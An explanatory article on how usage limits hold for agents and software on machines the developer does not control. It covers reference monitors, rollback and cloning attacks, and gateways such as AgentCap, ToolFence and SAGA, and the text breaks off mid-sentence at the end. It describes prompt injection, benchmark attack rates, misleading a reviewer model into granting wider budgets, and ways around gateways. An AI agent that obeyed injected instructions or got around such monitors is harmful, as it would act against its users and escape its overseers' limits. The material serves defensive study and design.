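# Enforcing usage limits on software that runs outside the developer's control

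## What a usage limit is and what it needs in order to hold

A usage limit caps the number of times a program can do something. Sellers of music, software and prepaid phone calls have relied on such limits for decades. Limits can now also apply to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. A developer may want to give an agent a payment key or a powerful tool but cap how often the agent uses it. Whether the cap holds depends largely on who controls the machine that counts the uses.

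Suppose a bookkeeping agent runs on a customer's laptop, and its developer allows it to send ten payments before someone reviews the account. The simplest way to enforce this limit is to store the number 10 in a file on the laptop. The agent checks the number before each payment and lowers it by one. But the customer owns the laptop, so she can change the number back to 10 whenever she likes, or delete the code that checks it.

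The *holder* is the program, agent or device to which the developer issued the right and against which uses of that right are counted. In this example, it is the agent. The *host* is the laptop, and the term also covers the person who controls it, who need not be the owner. A thief, a virus with administrator rights and an agent that can run any command on the machine all have the host's powers, so a limit that fails against the owner will also fail against them.

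A limit of ten uses sets only a maximum. If the laptop crashes and one use is wasted, the customer has reason to complain, but the limit has still held. The limit also doesn't restrict the size or recipient of a payment, which require separate rules.

### Capabilities and access lists

Before a system can count the uses of a right, it needs a record of the right. This record can be thought of as a table with a row for each program, a column for each object (a file, a bank account, a printer) and, in each cell, the operations that the program may perform on the object. Real systems store the table in pieces. Each column becomes an access list naming everyone who may use the object, and each row becomes a list of the program's *capabilities*. A capability is an unforgeable token or reference that gives whoever validly holds it the right to perform a stated operation on a stated object.

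According to *Early Capability Architectures*, the word "capability" dates from 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT used it in their design for a supervisor, the core of an operating system, that would let many programs share one computer. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a capability as a kind of ticket. The payment service can inspect this ticket instead of identifying the caller and then looking it up, as it would have to do with an access list.

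In Dennis and Van Horn's design, the supervisor kept each program's capabilities in a list, and the program referred to them by number without ever holding them itself. It could not forge an entry because it could not write to the list. An agent on a stranger's laptop shares no supervisor with the payment service, so its capability is typically a string of bits with a digital signature that only someone with the issuer's secret key can produce. The signature prevents forgery but not copying, since a copy of a signed string is identical to the original. Copying matters little when the right is unlimited, because a second copy lets the same holder do nothing new. But a second copy of the right to send ten payments may let the holder send ten more.

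A *usage-limited capability* is a capability that its holder may exercise at most n times. Something has to block any attempt at use n + 1.

### The reference monitor

Computer security calls that component a reference monitor, and its definition goes back to work for the US Air Force in 1972. The Air Force wanted to put users with different security clearances on the same computer. Walls and guards kept outsiders away, but they were no help against a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs to take over the operating system. The proposed defence was a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs, and it had to meet three requirements:

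- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it, without exception.
- It is small enough for analysis and tests that are demonstrably complete.

The last of these is there for the sake of the other two. Without it, nobody could know whether they held.

The Honeywell 635, a computer of the period, missed all three. Its hardware had a register that confined a user's program to its own area of memory, which is a monitor of sorts. For input and output, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several exercises in breaking into it had already succeeded.

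The concept also assumes that the system identifies its users correctly, that the hardware works, that communications are secure and that the machine is physically safe. These assumptions were reasonable in 1972, when the computer sat in a guarded room and the malicious user sat at a terminal. With the bookkeeping agent, the possible adversary owns both the computer and the room it sits in.

### Why a count differs from an ordinary right

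Exercising an ordinary access right does not use it up. If an agent may read a ledger, every request to read it gets the same decision until an administrator revokes the right. Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, find this assumption at the core of more than thirty years of work on access control, and their usage control model (UCON) does not make it.

A UCON decision can depend on three things: authorizations, which concern the requester and the object; obligations, which are things the requester must do, such as accept a licence; and conditions, which concern the surroundings, such as the time of day. The model calls facts about requesters and objects attributes. In older models, only an administrator changes these, as when the personnel department updates a job title. UCON's important addition for counting is the *mutable* attribute, which the system changes as a side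 effect of use, such as a prepaid balance that falls each time someone spends from it.

Write c for the number of uses left. The rule for the payment agent is then:

> permit if c is above 0, then set c to c − 1

Park and Sandhu give almost exactly this rule for capabilities. An entry in a holder's list names a group of objects, an operation and a number k. The monitor may allow the operation only if k is at least 1, and it replaces k with k − 1 before the use begins. Prepaid credit works the same way, with the price of the item in place of the 1. The monitor can still refuse a request that passes this test if another rule forbids it.

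Access lists and capabilities usually achieve the same control, but Park and Sandhu point out that they differ when each use lowers a count. Suppose the access list of one bank account grants ten payments to the group "bookkeeping agents". All the agents in the group then share those ten payments, and another account would have its own count. If one agent's capability instead grants ten payments from the group "client accounts", that agent has ten across all those accounts, and a second agent has its own ten. To limit each agent, a developer needs the capability version or an access list with a separate entry for every agent.

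The count can also be attached to the object. *Attribute Mutability in Usage Control* (Park, Zhang and Sandhu, 2004) discusses an early policy of Apple's iTunes store, which let a user burn an identical list of songs to CD ten times. In the paper's model, the list has an attribute for the number of burnings still available, and each burning reduces it by one. A changed list is a different object with its own count. The designer of a limit has to decide exactly what carries the count and how easily a user can get another one.

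Park and colleagues also distinguish temporary attributes, which exist only during a single use, from persistent ones, which later decisions need. A phone call's running time is temporary, while the number of payments left is persistent. That number has to outlast each payment, and in practice a restart of the laptop, so it must be stored between uses.

Let u be the number of uses so far. At the start c is n and u is 0, so c + u = n. Each permitted use takes one from c and adds one to u, which leaves the sum at n. Since the rule never lets c fall below 0, u can never exceed n. This proof assumes that there is only one c, that nothing except the rule changes it, and that no use bypasses the rule. Park and Sandhu acknowledge that decisions based on attributes need a trusted source for the values and for their timeliness, and that mutable attributes must also be changed in a trusted way. They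 leave it to whoever builds the system to meet these requirements.

### The copying argument

Suppose the developer abandons the plain file and does much better work. The count now sits in an encrypted database. The program checks its own code for alterations, and it is so well disguised that the customer can neither read the count nor edit it. She still controls the disk and the memory, and so all of the agent's state. That is enough:

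1. Before the first payment she copies the entire state of the agent: the program, its keys and the database. The count in the copy is 10.
2. She lets the agent send ten payments. The count falls to 0, and the agent refuses to send an eleventh.
3. She stops the agent and puts the copy back in place of the current state. The count is 10.
4. She starts the agent again, and it sends ten more.

After m rounds the agent has sent 10m payments, even though it followed the rule in every round. The customer did not have to break the encryption or understand the program. Restoring an earlier saved state to regain uses is called *rollback*. *Cloning* gets the same result without waiting for one round to finish before starting the next. The customer starts several copies of the agent from the same saved state, on one laptop or on twenty, and each copy sends the ten payments that state allows. Neither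 takes much skill, since ordinary virtual-machine software can save and restore a whole computer on command.

Even a cleverer program could not detect the reset by itself, because what a program does depends on its state and its inputs. After step 3 the state is identical to what it was before step 1, and the inputs all arrive through the host. The program can check the time, but the host sets the clock. It can leave a hidden mark elsewhere on the disk, but the host can copy the whole disk. If it tries to contact the developer, the host can block the message or replay an old reply. Requiring an answer to a new random question prevents replay, but the limit then depends on another machine that records the agent's usage. Something outside the host's control must distinguish the second round from the first, either such a server or a chip with a monotonic counter, which can go up but never return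 to an earlier value. Cryptographers have turned this informal argument into a formal impossibility result for software alone.

Signing the count does not stop the customer from reusing an old one. Suppose the developer signs each new record of the count, such as "agent 17, six payments left", and the agent stores the record on the laptop and shows it before the next payment. The signing key has to stay with the developer, because the customer could extract it from the laptop and sign any count she liked. Even without the key, she can keep a copy of the first record, which has ten payments left, and restore it when the ten are gone. The agent then presents that record again, and it passes every signature check because the developer did sign it. The signature proves that the count is authentic but not that it has *freshness*, the property of being the latest count. Adding a serial number to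 each record does not solve the problem, because whoever checks the record must know the latest serial number, and that number also needs to be stored where the customer cannot restore an earlier value.

Engineers can make that place small. Digital-rights management, which controls what buyers do with music or books on their own devices, ran into the problem early. A consumer could save the local database of purchases, buy something, and then restore the saved copy to avoid paying. Keeping the database on a server would have prevented this, but the goods would not have worked without a connection. Maheshwari, Vingralek and Shapiro (2000), in *How to Build a Trusted Database System on Untrusted Storage*, kept the encrypted database on the untrusted device and put only a hash of it in a small trusted store. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the data, and any change to the data changes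 it. If the consumer restores an old copy of the database, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the trusted store. A fingerprint of a few dozen bytes can therefore be used to check a database of any size, provided that the consumer cannot roll back those bytes. Without trusted storage, the consumer can restore the fingerprint along with the database, and the copying argument applies as before.

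### Six requirements

The short proof that c + u stays at n fails whenever one of its assumptions does. Going through the ways in which that can happen gives a list of what a usage limit needs:

1. Every path to the resource passes the monitor. If the payment key also works from another program, payments go out while c stays where it was.
2. The monitor is intact. Whoever can delete the instruction that lowers c has an unlimited right.
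3. The monitor's state is fresh. Otherwise rollback raises c again, and cloning replaces the one c of the proof with many.
4. The charge is atomic: the monitor checks the remaining count and reduces it in one indivisible step.
5. Each use counts against the right holder. A monitor that takes one agent for another will charge the wrong count.
6. A holder cannot cheaply obtain a second allowance. Ten payments per agent mean little if a new agent costs nothing.

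The charge must be atomic even when nobody is acting maliciously. Suppose c is 1 and two requests arrive together. Without atomicity, both can read 1, go ahead and write 0, so two payments leave the account but c falls by only one. To coordinate parallel processes, Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 design included an instruction that lowered a count and tested it for zero, and they required that no other process touch the count between those steps. *Specifying a Usage Control System*, which works on a successor to UCON, still names concurrency among the challenges of specifying a practical system.

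The order in which a monitor makes a payment and counts it also matters, because the payment and the count are often on different machines and no single instruction covers both. If the monitor pays first and the power fails before it updates the count, the payment is not counted against the limit. If it updates the count first, the holder loses a use when the power fails before the payment. Updating the count first is therefore the safe order for a limit of at most n.

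The fifth and sixth requirements concern identity. The fifth fails if the customer copies the agent's credentials into a program of her own. If the monitor keeps a single count for those credentials, the account still makes only ten payments in total, but they may not be the ones the developer had in mind, because the limit is no longer tied to this particular agent. The sixth fails if the customer can register the agent again under a new e-mail address. Even a monitor that works perfectly will then keep two separate counts of ten, allowing her twenty payments.

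### What fails when the host is not trusted

If the monitor and its count run in ordinary software on the customer's laptop, most of the requirements on the list fail by default. The monitor cannot be guaranteed to stay intact, because the customer can alter any program on the machine. Even if she alters nothing, its state cannot be guaranteed to be fresh, because she can save a copy and restore it later. She also controls the holder's identity, since she can read the agent's keys from memory and lend them to any other program. Charges can still be atomic within a single running copy, where an ordinary lock keeps two requests apart, but this doesn't enforce the limit across clones, because each clone has its own lock and count.

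Whether every path passes through the monitor depends on where the operation takes effect. The customer can decrypt a file or run a model already on her laptop without anyone else's cooperation, so once she has the key or the model in usable form, she can bypass the monitor. But a payment needs a bank. If the bank accepts payments from this account only through the developer's server, she can't bypass the server by changing anything on the laptop.

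In that arrangement the developer can also move the monitor to the server. Keeping the monitor intact, the count fresh and each charge atomic is then ordinary engineering on a machine the developer controls. But the server still identifies the holder only by its credentials, which remain on the laptop.

A second allowance is the only item on the list that does not depend on trust in the host. It depends on how the developer grants rights, how easily a user can get a new account or device, and whether anyone checks. A customer who reinstalls the agent after a disk failure may be allowed another ten payments without having attacked anything.

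## A gateway that counts an agent's tool calls: AgentCap and ToolFence

A developer who cannot trust the customer's laptop can move the count to a server. A *gateway* is a reference monitor that sits between an agent and its tools and forwards only the calls it has authorised. The bookkeeping agent sends each payment request to the gateway, which lowers the count and passes the request to the bank. Restoring last week's copy of the customer's laptop does not change this count, whereas it would change a budget checked by the agent's own process.

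Two systems from 2026, AgentCap and ToolFence, count an agent's calls in this way. They were designed mainly to guard against *prompt injection* rather than the laptop's owner. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent's language model follows them as if the user had written them. A gateway can treat both threats alike up to a point, because in both cases it receives requests that the developer did not intend and cannot rely on the agent to hold them back. But the owner can also look for a way around the gateway.

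### Why a token cannot store its own count

Services often give the holder a signed token so that any of their servers can check a right without looking it up. *Macaroons*, a token format that Birgisson and colleagues published in 2014, also let the holder narrow the right and pass it on. The service has a secret key K and a keyed hash H, a fingerprint that nobody can compute without the key. It first hashes the token's identifier. Whoever holds the token can then add a restriction, called a caveat, by using the current hash as the key for the next one:

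> h₀ = H(K, identifier)
>
> h₁ = H(h₀, "only account 12")
>
> h₂ = H(h₁, "at most 10 payments")

The finished token contains the identifier, the caveats and the last hash. The service knows K, so it can recompute the chain and check that the last hash matches. To remove a caveat, the holder would need the hash that came before it, and the last hash does not reveal that.

The token can state the limit of ten, which never changes, but the service has to store the number of uses so far under the token's identifier. If the agent instead added a caveat to the token after each payment ("at most 9 payments", then "at most 8", and so on), the host could keep the earlier token, just as it could keep an earlier signed record of the count. A caveat restricts someone who receives the narrowed token from another holder, but not anyone who already had the wider one.

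This removes part of the appeal of tokens. A server that knows K can check the account number or an expiry date without help. But to check the count, every server that accepts the token needs the latest number.

### AgentCap: signed claims and live state

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses a policy engine to issue tokens and a gateway to check them. The agent reaches its tools through a wrapper for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other software. When the model generates a tool call, the wrapper sends an authorization request to the policy engine. If the engine approves the call, it signs a short-lived token. The agent sends this token with the call, and the gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the tool.

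The token has thirteen fields:

- its own identifier, the agent, the session, the time of issue and the expiry time
- the action, the resource and the declared intent, such as paying a bill
- the initial call budget, b
- the agent's trust score at the time of issue
- the capabilities that the agent must already hold, and the groups of capabilities that it may not combine with this one
- a reference to the entry in the audit log

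The signature fixes all of these when the token is issued. After that, the gateway tracks whether anyone has revoked the token and the remaining budget, c, which starts at b and falls with each call. Besides the signature, the gateway checks that the token has not expired or been revoked, that c is above 0, that the agent presenting the token is the one named in it, and that the requested action and resource match those in the token.

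Token expiry limits how many counts the gateway has to store. Once a token has expired, the gateway can delete its count, since it will refuse the token anyway. If it deleted the count earlier, it could no longer tell a used-up token from a new one.

In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money has a budget of 1 and a lifetime of 30 seconds, but an agent can make another payment by requesting another token. The policy engine issues a token when seven conditions hold: the agent is not in quarantine, the tool is in the catalogue, sensitive arguments come from acceptable sources, the policy permits the declared intent, the trust score is high enough, the agent holds the prerequisite tokens, and the new token would not complete a forbidden combination. None of these conditions limits how many tokens an agent can receive. A developer who wants to allow ten payments per agent would have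 to add a count to the policy engine or issue a single longer-lived token with a budget of 10. A customer who can register several agents would still get a separate count for each one.

The trust score is also live state. It starts at 0.8 by default. Each refusal by the policy engine multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal outcome raises it by 1% of the gap between it and 1. After three refusals the score is 0.274 and the agent goes into quarantine. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment, so by these formulas a single refusal blocks payments, and an agent that started at 0.8 needs 79 normal outcomes to return to that score. An attacker whose email provokes one forbidden request could therefore stop the agent from making payments for some time.

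### Delegating a count

An agent can pass part of its right to another agent in the same session. Suppose the parent's token has budget b, expiry e and remaining delegation depth d, and the child's has b′, e′ and d′. AgentCap requires the same action and resource in both, and

> b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

When the child makes a call, the gateway follows the chain from the child's token back to the one the policy engine signed. It checks the signature and the revocation status at every step.

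A supervisor agent with 5 uses can give three workers 5 uses each, because each delegation satisfies b′ ≤ b. If the gateway counts each token's calls separately, the workers can make 15 calls in total, and the supervisor can still make its own 5. The condition on d limits the length of a chain but not the number of branches. If every holder delegates 5 uses to three others and chains may be three steps long, an original allowance of 5 produces 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 delegated tokens, which together allow 195 calls.

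There are two ways to keep the total at 5. One is to split the budget, subtracting whatever the supervisor hands out from its own share. It might give the workers 2, 2 and 1 and keep nothing. For any token, the holder's own uses plus the budgets of the token's children may not exceed b. Each token can have its own counter, even on a different gateway, but a worker that has used up its 2 must stop even if another worker never needed its share.

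The other option is to count each call against every token in the chain. Each worker's token still has a budget of 5, but each call lowers both the worker's count and the supervisor's, and the gateway refuses the call if either is at 0. One worker can then use all 5 if the others use none. The drawback is that the gateway must check and lower every count in the chain in one atomic step, because otherwise two workers could both take the supervisor's last use.

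Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao specify the inequality but not which of these rules, if either, the gateway follows. They do not state whether a child's call counts against its parent's budget or whether siblings share a budget. They also define b as the initial budget, and the gateway compares the child with a snapshot of the parent's constraints taken at delegation. Read literally, this would let a supervisor that has already made four of its five calls delegate five more. In their tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to escalate delegated authority or reuse it across unrelated sessions, but they report no test in which siblings jointly exceed the parent's budget. The gateway already visits every token in the chain, so counting a call against each of them looks like a modest change.

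### Stolen tokens

A thief may find a token in a log file and copy it. As with any copied credential, a single count at the gateway prevents the copy from adding to the total number of calls allowed, but the thief can choose how to use those calls.

AgentCap's gateway checks the identity of the agent presenting the token, but the paper does not describe what evidence the agent must give. A name would not be enough, because a thief could give the same one. The usual remedy is *proof of possession*, in which the issuer puts the fingerprint of a public key in the token, and the agent uses the matching private key to sign each request together with a new random number. The gateway checks the signature and rejects the request if the number has already been used. DPoP, an internet standard from 2023, adds this kind of signature to web services' access tokens.

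Proof of possession stops a thief who has only the token, but not the host, who can copy the agent's private key along with the token. It ties the count to a single agent only if the key is stored where the host cannot read it.

### ToolFence: reserve, dispatch, settle

Lowering the count of remaining uses before a payment keeps the agent within its limit but wastes a use if the payment fails. ToolFence restores that use when it can confirm that no payment was made.

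In *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a language model translates the user's request into capabilities before the agent reads any outside material. A capability specifies the tool, its effect, the permitted values or sources of its sensitive arguments, and the maximum number of calls. For the request "pay BillPay $100", the capability permits one call to the payment tool with exactly that recipient and amount. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, then checks each tool call against the capabilities.

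Each capability has one counter for free uses and one for held uses. A call changes them as follows:

1. Reserve: in one atomic step, the monitor checks the call and moves one use from free to held.
2. Dispatch: the monitor sends the call to the tool.
3. Settle: if a receipt confirms that the call took effect, the held use is spent. If the monitor can verify that the call did not take effect, the use becomes free again. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays held until someone finds out.

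With a limit of ten payments, the counters might develop like this:

| Event | Free | Held | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor reserves payment A | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Bank confirms A | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Monitor reserves payment B | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Bank rejects B because the recipient's account is closed | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Monitor reserves payment C | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Connection drops before the bank answers | 8 | 1 | 1 |

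Free, held and spent uses always add up to 10. Each payment the bank has made corresponds to one use that is either spent or still held, so there can never be more than 10 payments. After the last row, the bank has made one or two payments, and the monitor has set aside enough uses for two.

Many programs treat a missing answer as a failure and try again, which is dangerous here. If the monitor released the held use after a minute but payment C had gone through, the agent could make an eleventh payment. The safe course is to attach a unique number to each payment so that the monitor can later check with the bank whether it went through. Until the bank replies, the customer may have one use fewer than she is entitled to, but the agent cannot exceed the limit.

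If the gateway returns a use when a call fails, anyone who can forge a failure report can get a use back for a call that succeeded. A customer who runs the tool on her own laptop can write such a report herself, so reports have to come from a party she does not control, such as the bank.

ToolFence exempts calls that only read data from the budget, along with capabilities marked as reusable. A developer who wants to allow at most ten database queries would have to change the exemption for reads. If the agent needs a capability that the initial plan left out, a separate language model reviews the request and may grant a new one with its own budget. This often lets a legitimate task finish, but the real limit becomes the original budget n plus whatever the reviewer adds. Each task also starts with new capabilities so, as with AgentCap, a cap over the agent's whole life would need a separate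 count that continues across tasks.

### One limit, several gateways

A single gateway is a bottleneck, and nobody can work if it goes down, so a large service will run several. Suppose an agent may make 100 calls, and four gateways each keep their own count of the calls remaining, which they compare from time to time. If the agent sends 100 calls to each gateway before they next compare counts, all four accept them, and the agent has made 400 calls. This has the same effect as cloning the agent, but here the developer has copied the monitor instead.

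Comparing the copies more often reduces the excess but doesn't eliminate it. If 40 uses were left at the last comparison, a fast agent can make up to 160 calls through the four gateways before the next comparison. That excess may be acceptable for a limit that protects a server from overload, but probably not for a limit on payments.

Giving each gateway a fixed share of 25 calls solves this, because the shares add up to 100 whatever happens to the network. But if all the agent's calls arrive at the same gateway, it refuses the 26th even though the other gateways still have 75 calls left.

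A compromise is a central ledger that issues uses in small blocks. A gateway takes ten uses, counts them down locally and then requests more. The ledger lowers its own count before it issues a block, so a lost message can waste uses but can't create extra ones. When a gateway crashes with six uses left in its block, the ledger must treat them as spent until the developer can establish otherwise, just as ToolFence keeps a use on hold when the outcome is unknown. A gateway cut off from the ledger must refuse calls once its block is empty.

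The simplest exact solution sends every charge to one ledger. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) does this for a budget of risk rather than of calls. Before an action, the system estimates how much more loss it could cause than a safe alternative and atomically reserves that amount from the ledger, so two agents that share a budget cannot both use the same remainder. AgentCap's gateway takes a median of about 80 microseconds to verify a token, so a network round trip to a remote ledger would probably take longer than the verification.

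Chen also discusses a way of gaming limits that applies to counts. If five small refunds amount to one large refund, the system charges them to the same budget, so the agent gains nothing by splitting the refund. A limit on the number of calls instead gives the agent a reason to combine actions. For example, a payment tool that accepts a list of fifty recipients lets the agent make fifty payments for one use. The developer should define a use by what happens at the bank rather than by how many messages pass the gateway.

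Even a single ledger can lose freshness by accident. If its disk fails and the developer restores last night's backup, the restored counts leave out every use since the backup, so those uses can be made again. Tokens that last 30 seconds will have expired by the time the ledger is back, so nobody can reuse them, but for a monthly limit the developer has to rebuild the count from the bank's records.

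### What the evaluations measured

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of prompt-injection attacks. AgentDojo gives an agent tools for banking, travel, Slack and office work and plants instructions in the data it reads. They used its 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked cases. InjecAgent supplied another 1,054 attacked cases. They ran two OpenAI models with and without AgentCap:

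| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% and 5.09% | 73.61% and 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% and 0% | 75.68% and 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% and 8.63% | 74.10% and 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% and 0% | 72.96% and 65.37% |

On tasks without an attack, AgentCap lowered completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown. The researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies before the evaluation and did not adjust them afterwards, but they had the user task descriptions when they wrote them. A developer whose customers make unforeseen requests would have a harder time writing policies. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o either targeted only the text of the agent's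 answer, which a gateway for tool calls does not control, or used arguments and data fields that the policy did not cover.

These figures are for the whole system and do not isolate the effect of the count. A smaller controlled scenario comes closer. It included three malicious calls, and AgentCap blocked all three while completing the intended work. A version that checked only the token's lifetime and budget admitted eight calls before the budget ran out. The count worked as designed, but it could not block a malicious call while any budget remained.

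Li and colleagues evaluated ToolFence on four benchmarks and four models. No AgentDojo attack succeeded on any model, and with Qwen3-max the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. On a subset of 200 cases, tasks took 1.63 times as long as without a defence. ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, where the attacker spreads a misleading story over several records that the agent reads one after another. Between 20.1% and 38.3% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. One cause was that the reviewing model could mistake the malicious step for a necessary part of the task and grant overly broad permissions. An attacker who can mislead the reviewing model can therefore get a larger budget without breaking the counter.

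They also measured what the budget adds to the other checks. From runs of a small model, Qwen3-8B, they assembled 285 unauthorised and 227 legitimate requests and applied the checks cumulatively. The table gives the share of unauthorised requests that got through:

| Checks in force | AgentDojo Banking | Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool | 89.29% | 89.05% |
| and right source for the arguments | 84.52% | 79.60% |
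| and right stage of the task | 45.24% | 39.80% |
| and budget not exhausted | 5.95% | 0% |

The budget check stopped 113 requests that had passed every other check, and none of the checks refused a legitimate request. This is weaker evidence for counting than it seems, because the researchers themselves added attempts to reuse an exhausted grant to the test set, and a budget check will stop those almost by definition. The experiment shows that the counter works and that the other checks do not make it redundant, but it cannot show how often real attackers try to repeat a call.

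The five requests that passed all four checks came from one task, in which the user's own request described the attacker's account as a new landlord's. The source and stage were correct, and none of the budget had been used.

### How many calls, not which ones

Benchmarks like these contain a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who studies the defence may do better. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, cites work in which adaptive attacks got past twelve defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Dongol proves theorems about a simplified agent and checks them with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies proofs.

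In Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, a trusted planner fixes the agent's steps before the agent reads anything untrusted. The attacker chooses which text the language model will mistake for an instruction and when it will obey. Dongol compares this agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys such text. The agent is *relatively secure* if it leaks only secrets that the reference agent could also leak. This definition allows an assistant to send out a calendar when that is its job.

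One of the monitors is a call budget. In an example called Budget Race, Alice's agent may send one message. Its plan is to read her calendar and a password reset code, then read an email, and reply with the calendar if the email is a meeting request. The attacker emails a meeting request and also asks for the reset code. The model sends the code before the plan reaches its own reply. That message uses up the budget, so the monitor blocks Alice's real reply.

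Dongol proves that the agent in this case stays within its limit of one message and still leaks a secret that the reference agent never sends. As he puts it, a budget "bounds how many calls happen, not which ones", and whoever calls first gets to use it.

In a second example, Budget First, the agent sends the calendar before it reads the email. This uses up the budget before the attack arrives, so the monitor refuses every injected attempt to send, whatever its wording or timing. The proof covers only injected send calls. The monitor still allows requests to read the inbox, and the attacker can see those requests in this model, so a request containing a secret could leak it.

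Spending the budget first is good advice when the task allows it, but a bookkeeping agent has to read an invoice before paying it, so it also needs a check on the content of the call. Dongol compares two forms of user approval. If Alice approves the next use of the sending tool, an injected message can use up her approval, as in Budget Race, whereas if she approves the exact reply, only that reply can go out. Even then, a small leak remains, because an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether a secret equals the approved text.

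A ToolFence capability resembles approval of an exact call. For the $100 payment, fixing the recipient stops the agent from paying someone else, and the budget of 1 stops it from paying BillPay twice. When Li and colleagues removed the checks on arguments, such as the recipient, but kept the rest, the share of successful attacks in one test rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

Dongol's theorems do not cover agents whose language model chooses each call as it goes along. Agents under AgentCap work this way, so the guarantee for Budget First does not apply to them. Budget Race is still a warning, since an agent with more freedom can make the same mistake.

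### Paths around the gateway

All four papers assume that the agent can reach its tools only through the gateway. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao exclude adversaries who can bypass the tool interface, and Li and colleagues assume a trusted controller between the model and the tools. Dongol makes the same assumption in his theorems and notes that it fails if the agent runs a browser outside the monitor's control. Chen's design never gives the model the payment service's password or key, and the threat model excludes stolen credentials.

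This is often reasonable against prompt injection, because the attacker can act only through the calls that the model makes. Against the host, it depends on where the tool's real credential is stored. Suppose the bank's key is in a configuration file on the customer's laptop. She can then pay through the bank directly, and so can an agent that can read files and run commands. The gateway would still show ten payments left, so its count would no longer limit how many are made.

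It is easy to accidentally set up a gateway that can be bypassed. An MCP server, the program that gives an agent access to a tool, can run on the user's own machine and read the tool's key from a local file. A remote gateway in front of that server limits only those who choose to go through it. To close the gap, the developer has to keep the key on the gateway, cancel any older keys that have been on the user's machine, and make sure the bank accepts no other credential for the account.

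A permitted call can return something that lets the customer bypass the gateway. If the agent asks for access to an account and the tool returns a login cookie that is valid for an hour, the gateway counts one use, but the customer can use the cookie as often as she likes until it expires. To limit payments, the gateway has to make each payment itself and return only a confirmation.

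## Agents on different owners' machines: contact limits in SAGA

A gateway works for a developer who controls a tool or holds its key. But the bookkeeping agent may also have to request copies of invoices from a supplier's agent, which runs on the supplier's computer. The supplier has its own reasons to cap these requests, since each request takes computing time and gives an outside program another chance to manipulate the supplier's agent.

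*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes an architecture for agents that belong to different users and run on those users' devices. A central service, the Provider, introduces agents to each other, and they then communicate directly. The Provider counts the introductions, and the receiving agent counts the requests it gets.

### Registration, policy and keys

A user registers with the Provider under an email address, and an outside identity service confirms that a human is behind the account. To register each agent, she then chooses a name, generates keys and signs a record of the agent's device and network address. The Provider checks that the name and address are not already taken and adds its own signature.

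The owner also gives each agent a contact policy, a list of rules that pair a pattern of agent names with a budget. For example, a rule can allow any calendar agent from company.com ten introductions. If several rules match, the most specific one applies, and a budget of −1 blocks the agent.

Each introduction uses up a *one-time key*. The user uploads the public halves of a batch of these keys to the Provider, and her agent keeps the secret halves. An agent that wants to contact hers gets one public half from the Provider and exchanges it for an access token that her agent creates. The token contains an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the public key of the agent that may use it.

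Three of these items carry a count:

| Item | What it limits | Who stores and checks the count |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of one-time keys | Introductions to this agent by all others together | Provider |
| Contact budget | Introductions of one particular agent to this one | Provider |
| Access token | Requests made with that token | Receiving agent |

With a budget of k introductions and Q requests per token, one agent can send another at most kQ requests before the receiving user renews the budget.

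### Thirty requests, step by step

Say the supplier sets k to 3 and Q to 10. The contact then goes as follows:

1. The bookkeeping agent asks the Provider for the invoice agent. The Provider finds the matching rule, creates a counter for this pair of agents and sets it to 3.
2. The Provider returns the invoice agent's address and a one-time key, and lowers the counter to 2.
3. The bookkeeping agent checks the signatures, connects to the invoice agent and presents the one-time key along with its own signed record.
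4. The two agents derive a shared secret. If b is the bookkeeping agent's secret key and s the secret half of the one-time key, the public halves are gᵇ and gˢ, calculated modulo a large prime. Each side raises the other's public half to its own secret:

> (gᵇ)ˢ = (gˢ)ᵇ = gᵇˢ

5. The invoice agent encrypts a token under a key derived from this secret and sends it over.
6. The bookkeeping agent attaches the token to every request. The invoice agent checks that the token was issued to this agent, has not expired and has been used fewer than ten times.
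7. After ten requests the invoice agent rejects the token, and the bookkeeping agent has to go back to the Provider for another key.

After thirty requests, the third token is empty and the Provider's counter is at 0, so the Provider refuses to issue a fourth key. The agent may run out much sooner, because both sides discard a token once its task is finished. For example, three tasks of two requests each would use up the budget after six requests.

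In the published protocol, the Provider returns the key before it lowers the counter, so a crash between the two steps could let the agent obtain an extra key.

### Tests and overhead

Syros and colleagues ran eight attacks against their implementation. It rejected agents that had no valid certificate, no key or token, an expired or exhausted token, another agent's identity, another agent's token, or no permission under the contact policy. It also rejected an agent that tried to register copies of itself. In the remaining attack, the malicious agent had a valid token, and its requests went through until the token expired or ran out.

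*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2026), presented at the NDSS security conference, also includes proofs made with Verifpal and ProVerif, two programs that analyse cryptographic protocols. The properties it lists are authentication of registration and communication, and secrecy of communication. These properties concern the identity of the parties and the privacy of their messages, so the evidence that the contact limit is enforced comes mainly from the test with the exhausted token.

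The number of requests per token determines the overhead. For m requests, the extra time is

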